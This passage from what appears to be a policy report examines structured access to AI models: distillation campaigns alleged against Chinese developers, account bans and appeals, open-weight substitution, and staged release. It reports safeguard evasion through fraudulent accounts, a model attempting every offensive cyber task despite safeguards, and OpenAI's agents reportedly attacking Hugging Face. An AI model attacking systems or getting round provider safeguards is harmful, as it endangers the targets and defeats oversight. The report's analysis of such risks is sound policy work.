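The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the table overstates what an ordinary criminal would lose by being cut off. The public versions block much of this work, while Kimi K3 attempted every offensive task despite its safeguards. Someone without special access might already do better with Kimi K3, even though this open-weight model is weaker.

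AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On this view, keeping a model behind an API delays the spread of a capability by some months. That may be too short for many organisations to update their systems, but the delay starts again with each new model, so defenders with early access can stay ahead as long as the gap lasts.

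### What distillation takes away

Cutting off a customer's API access doesn't recover what the customer has already collected, and for a rival developer the most valuable thing to collect is training data. Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher.

1. The developer assembles prompts that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
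3. It shows the student each prompt and asks it to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choices more probable.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log *q*(next token in the teacher's answer)

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually chose, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If the student gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

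The student never receives the teacher's weights or safety classifiers, and its developer still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model. Anthropic says that its safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model, so a successful copy could be weaker than Claude but easier to misuse.

In February 2026, Anthropic made its first public allegations, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

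| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

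Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu, for example, allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests without telling the customers, and saved at least some of the answers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records and, in some of the February cases, with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting these competitors.

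On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency backed the general charge in a joint advisory, accusing Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (Associated Press, 2026). The agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and said Beijing was probably aware. OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025.

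None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's February allegations, publicly or to journalists, when TechInformed published its report. In July, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American claim that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

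Western critics similarly point out that American laboratories defend their own collection of other people's writing as fair use while condemning distillation (Fortune, 2026). Distillation also happens outside China, as Musk's reported admission about xAI shows. The charge of hypocrisy matters to fairness, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens a cut-off. OpenAI threatened to stop serving Cursor in August 2026, partly because of what xAI had done, but doing so could not have removed OpenAI's influence from Grok.

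How much a student model learns beyond the topics in its training data is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 does so much better on general tests than on exploits. Claude's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a student model would find few examples of that work in Claude's answers. If that is right, filters protect a capability even when people can copy the model's other capabilities.

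Anthropic, by contrast, found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers it learns from hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. Both claims could be true, since a student could learn enough general skill to improve at cyber tasks and still lack the specialised knowledge that the hardest exploits need. Kimi K3's results fit that description, but they would also fit a model that was some months behind. Anthropic describes its research too briefly for readers to judge the size of the effect.

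Providers try to reduce what a student model can learn from each answer. Anthropic shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which it says makes the transcripts less useful for training. It has also built classifiers to detect distillation and shares technical information with other laboratories. But even early detection has limits. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and followed the campaign through to the launch.

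Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that an API call is not an export. If he is right, export controls offer little extra help against distillation. Controls on chips may do more. Anthropic argues that they also limit distillation, since large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

### Who pays for the control

Revocation first harms honest users whom a provider mistakes for attackers. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sixteenfold rise may largely reflect fake accounts that networks create in bulk. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans (3.3% of appeals).

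Revocability burdens even builders whom nobody suspects of anything, because a control that can stop an attacker can stop them too. Every version of structured access described here relies on the same contracts, classifiers and government letters that make building on an API risky.

A few companies also control access. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power in AI companies, which have commercial reasons for their decisions. The first of his two replies was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children.

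He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power. Everyone who downloads it can use it as they like but gains no say in how others use it. People who already have power may benefit most. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. A provider could use structured access to keep a repressive government from using a model.

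The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of this. Anthropic has cut off customers linked to rivals, so the worry about commercial motives was reasonable. In June 2026 a government did set the rules, by a letter that took effect immediately, with no published criteria and no appeal. Shevlane's first reply works only if the public body decides by a fair procedure, which he assumed but did not spell out. His handcuffs argument applies more strongly to a surveillance tool than to a general model. A small company that holds open weights gains no power over anyone else but escapes a provider's power over it, which is what European politicians wanted in June.

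AISI acknowledges that open weights allow private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and open research, and provide a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Its own researchers use open weights for some safety work. Shevlane hoped that better interfaces could recover some of these benefits by letting outside researchers test a hosted model or adjust it under supervision. He also proposed a shared organisation that would host many developers' models and decide who can use them. This would help small laboratories but make the organisation another single point of control.

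### Whether cut-offs push builders towards open weights

Cutting off builders can make revocation less effective if they respond by moving to open-weight models. The provider loses revenue from them and the ability to see misuse, while open-weight developers gain users. Attackers can also switch. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Chinese influence operations emphasized running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. Yet the two groups it banned in June had used ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI does not offer it, to write about American AI. OpenAI couldn't tell why they chose ChatGPT, but their choice suggests that convenience or quality still draws some hostile users to hosted models, where a provider can at least detect them.

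There is little evidence that the June suspension caused legitimate builders to switch, and no published usage figures appear to connect it to a rise in open-weight use. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 and the discounts Chinese companies offered to customers whom OpenAI blocked in 2024 show that builders look for substitutes, but both came before the suspension and so can't show its effect.

Even a clear rise in the use of open-weight models would be hard to interpret, because these models improved rapidly in the same weeks, with GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. They are also much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company that switched in August could have done so for the price alone. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi's free trial of a MiMo model in the spring brought a surge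 of international developers, without any cut-off.

Some defenders also need models that do not refuse security work. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off. This is only one case, but a provider's filter can interfere with this kind of defensive work.

### Identity checks, notice, appeals and staged release

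Providers and governments have four main ways to keep some control over dangerous uses while treating honest customers better.

| Policy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Harder for banned users to return | Miss stolen accounts; burden honest users |
| Notice before a cut-off | Builders have time to move | Attackers have time as well |
| Right of appeal | Corrects mistaken bans | Comes after the customer has lost access |
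| Staged release | Defenders get a head start | Favours the chosen partners |

Identity checks can help providers recognize people they have banned. Anthropic now sometimes requires users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not support, and bans those who fail. This targets the people most likely to be evading a ban and leaves most customers alone. Checking everyone would catch more fake accounts, but it would require millions of people to provide documents to stop a small minority. Neither approach stops a thief who has a genuine customer's key, so providers still have to watch for unusual activity on verified accounts.

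Long notice periods would help a builder like Windsurf, which had under five days to replace most of its Claude capacity. In cases of suspected distillation, they would defeat the purpose of cutting off access. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, 30 days' notice would allow another 90 million exchanges, more than five times the total in the February allegations. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A sensible rule would require notice when a provider withdraws access because of a model retirement, commercial dispute or policy change, and allow immediate suspension only when the provider has evidence of misuse.

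A right of appeal matters most where the provider can suspend without notice. It needn't weaken security, since the account can stay closed during the review. It needs a deadline, a written reason and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Anthropic's guidance for banned users sets no deadline and sends appeals to the company's own Safeguards team.

Staged release limits access to a model before builders come to depend on it. The developer first gives the model to government testers and selected defenders, then widens access as the safeguards hold up. The June 2026 executive order set out a voluntary version lasting up to 30 days. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It has also promised that its own staff will work alongside the testers.

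Giving defenders a month of access before the public release adds modestly to the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up. During that month, defenders face little competition from attackers using the same model. But someone has to choose which defenders get early access, and when Mythos 5 came back in June, hospitals and banks outside the United States had to wait.
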